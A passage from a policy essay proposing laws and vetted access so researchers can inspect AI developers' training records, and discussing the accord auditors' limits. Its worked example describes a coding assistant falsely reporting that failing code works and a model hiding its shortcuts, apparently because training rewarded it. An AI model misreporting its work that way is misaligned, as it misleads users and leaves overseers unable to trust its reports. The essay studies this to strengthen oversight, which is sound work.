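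A purpose test also lets developers dispute every request, and anyone can claim a safety purpose. The test would do least harm if it applied only to the most sensitive records and required requesters to intend to study how training shaped a model's behaviour and publish what they find. Requests for other records could follow the European Medicines Agency's practice of not asking why people want a document.

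### Limit what people may do with the records

A law could also bar people from using the records in a lawsuit or a competing product. The amended Section 220 lets companies restrict some uses of what shareholders see, and the European Medicines Agency allows only non-commercial use of the trial reports on its website. These limits would help safety researchers indirectly, because developers would have less reason to fight their requests.

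A ban on rivals using the records would be very hard to enforce. An engineer who has read a competitor's reward rules can't forget them, and the competitor would have to prove that a similar rule in another company's private code was copied. Such a ban would work better against resellers, because they have to advertise what they sell.

Barring the records from lawsuits could protect companies that had harmed people, although injured people could still get the same files through discovery, as copyright owners do now. American law already does something similar for air crashes. It keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages cases, but the underlying facts can reach the court by other means. The same protection might suit incident notes, where frankness matters most, but for source lists it would mainly deprive authors of evidence and do little for safety.

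### Give approved readers a room, a budget and a duty to publish

Reward code and full training logs are the hardest records to make public, but a vetted tier would let researchers study them where they are kept. An OpenAI pilot shows that a developer can arrange this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that from early December 2026 its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices reviewing the company's tests of its models' alignment. They will see selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and can use some of their own software, which together give them much more freedom than inspectors have in the copyright cases.

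Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about some of the gaps. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must also approve the staff, decides whether to grant further access and can ask for redactions. A law could give those decisions to a regulator and set deadlines for them. It would also need to avoid the slow start of Europe's scheme for platform data, perhaps by approving a research group once for several years instead of examining every project separately.

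The duty to publish should cover searches that find no problem as well as those with alarming results. Otherwise people would hear mainly about the alarming results, and nobody could tell how often searches found no problem.

A right to read training records is of little use to people who don't have time to read them. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two years of work for one person. A project of that size each year at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would need the equivalent of 12 full-time people, or less than 2% of the estimated 730 technical AI safety researchers. So there are enough researchers, but someone has to pay them and cover the computing costs.

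Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI will supply the computing power and workspace. A separate body could distribute money from a levy on large developers to pay for work that no developer had invited. The people running that body could still favour friends or fashionable topics. To limit this, the body could choose at random among proposals that met a published standard, and reserve some of the money for people who had never worked with the company they wanted to study.

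### One request under two laws

Suppose a researcher notices that a coding assistant often says its program works when the tests have failed. The researcher wants to know whether training rewarded the model for hiding errors.

| Step | Plain FOIA-style right | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the records | Guess what the developer keeps | Look up the training run in the index |
| Waiting | Join a queue full of questions about books and data sources | Join a shorter queue, because the lookup page and published lists answer most of those |
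| Reward rules | Probably blacked out as trade secrets | Read them in a secure room |
| Training logs | Probably withheld | Run software on them in the same room |
| Result | A few pages with the important numbers missing | A published comparison of rewards |

Under the plain right, the researcher asks for all records about how the company rewarded honesty about errors. The company replies that this is too broad and gives the researcher a few days to narrow it. The researcher doesn't know the name of the training run or of the system that graded the answers, so they guess. Months later the company releases a document with a heading such as "task completion" and the scoring rule blacked out. The researcher could sue, but would more likely move on to a model with open data.

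Under the combined design, the index lists three versions of the grading rules and an incident note about false reports of success. According to the note, which is already public, engineers replaced the second version after noticing the problem. The researcher applies to see the second and third versions and the logs from both periods.

The researcher then uses the test results to find attempts in which the program failed. The model's reasoning is not a reliable way to find them, because the model in Google's training run became less likely to mention its shortcuts. For each failed attempt, the software records whether the final answer disclosed the failure and what reward it earned. Because some tasks are harder than others, a fair comparison uses attempts at the same task.

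If answers that hid the failure averaged 0.7 points under the second version of the rules, and answers that admitted it averaged 0.4, the grader was rewarding the model for hiding errors, whatever the engineers intended. The evidence would be stronger if hiding also became more common while those rules applied and less common after they changed. Equal rewards would suggest another cause, such as the example conversations earlier in post-training. Either way, the researcher could publish the averages without revealing the grading code.

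OpenAI has already agreed to similar inspections by outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will test the claim that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, using training data, saved versions of the models and records of changes made during training. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. The combined design would open the same kinds of record to people the company had not chosen.

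Approval is the step most likely to fail, because it could take as long as it has under the Digital Services Act.

### Who decides what counts as a safety question

Several of these rules need someone to decide whether a request concerns safety, and every candidate has a weakness. Developers could reject awkward questions, and a government could favour its allies. A panel of experts would understand the subject best, but many of its members would know the developers personally.

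People already accuse the field of favouritism. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic. The newsletter quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR's severe review of Anthropic's risk report, published a month later, suggests that social ties don't always lead to lenient conclusions, though they could still affect who gets access.

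Secrecy makes the suspicion worse. In August 2026 the US government and leading AI companies met to discuss a voluntary framework for advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules are private and that smaller companies are unhappy about it. If the definition of a safety question were also secret, researchers who were turned away would have the same complaint.

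The definition could also exclude real problems. A panel worried about AI takeover might reject a question about why a chatbot flatters lonely teenagers, and a panel worried about children might reject one about takeover. Both questions are about behavior that the developer may not have intended, and inspectors could use the same reward rules and logs to answer them.

A safer rule would give priority to certain types of record, such as incident notes, and judge requesters by what they plan to do. FOIA defines the news media similarly, by what they do. As Kwoka quotes it, the definition covers anyone who gathers information of potential interest to part of the public, uses editorial skill to turn it into a distinct work and distributes that work. A similar rule could cover anyone who plans to analyse how training affected a model's behaviour and publish the results, with or without a university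 post. Such definitions can let businesses through, as when SECProbes got a news media label while selling information from SEC files. Requiring requesters to publish their results for free would exclude most businesses. The decision-maker could also publish its reasons for each refusal and hear appeals.

### What the White House accord's auditors could replace

Six companies have promised to allow outside audits, which might seem to make a public right unnecessary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check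 those controls and report to a board committee.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed in December to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding.

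Auditors could do much of what a vetted tier would do, and some of it better. They can examine a model before its release and watch how the company uses it internally, whereas someone who files a request usually does so afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that public transparency is not enough by itself, because many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. That is a good argument for having auditors, but it doesn't show that only they should see the records.

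Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from formal qualifications, but the objection is sound. Under the accord, an auditor that had helped design a company's controls could apparently also assess them.

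According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has presented its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules, which begins to address the gap Desai describes. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

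In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, far longer than Transluce's six weeks, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

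Developers also influence what auditors can tell the public. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Apollo Research has better terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The accord's four commitments, as Mascellino lists them, include reporting to the board but not publishing.

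No auditor would look up a novelist's book or help a reporter find out why a training run failed. An auditor also might not pursue an outsider's hunch, whereas the Tamiflu researchers could pursue their own by requesting the trial reports. Auditors depend on the company's continued cooperation, and the accord covers only the companies that signed it.

A law could connect audits to the public right to inspect by requiring auditors to publish a list of the records they examined and those the company refused to show them. A researcher with a question about one of those records would then know what to request.
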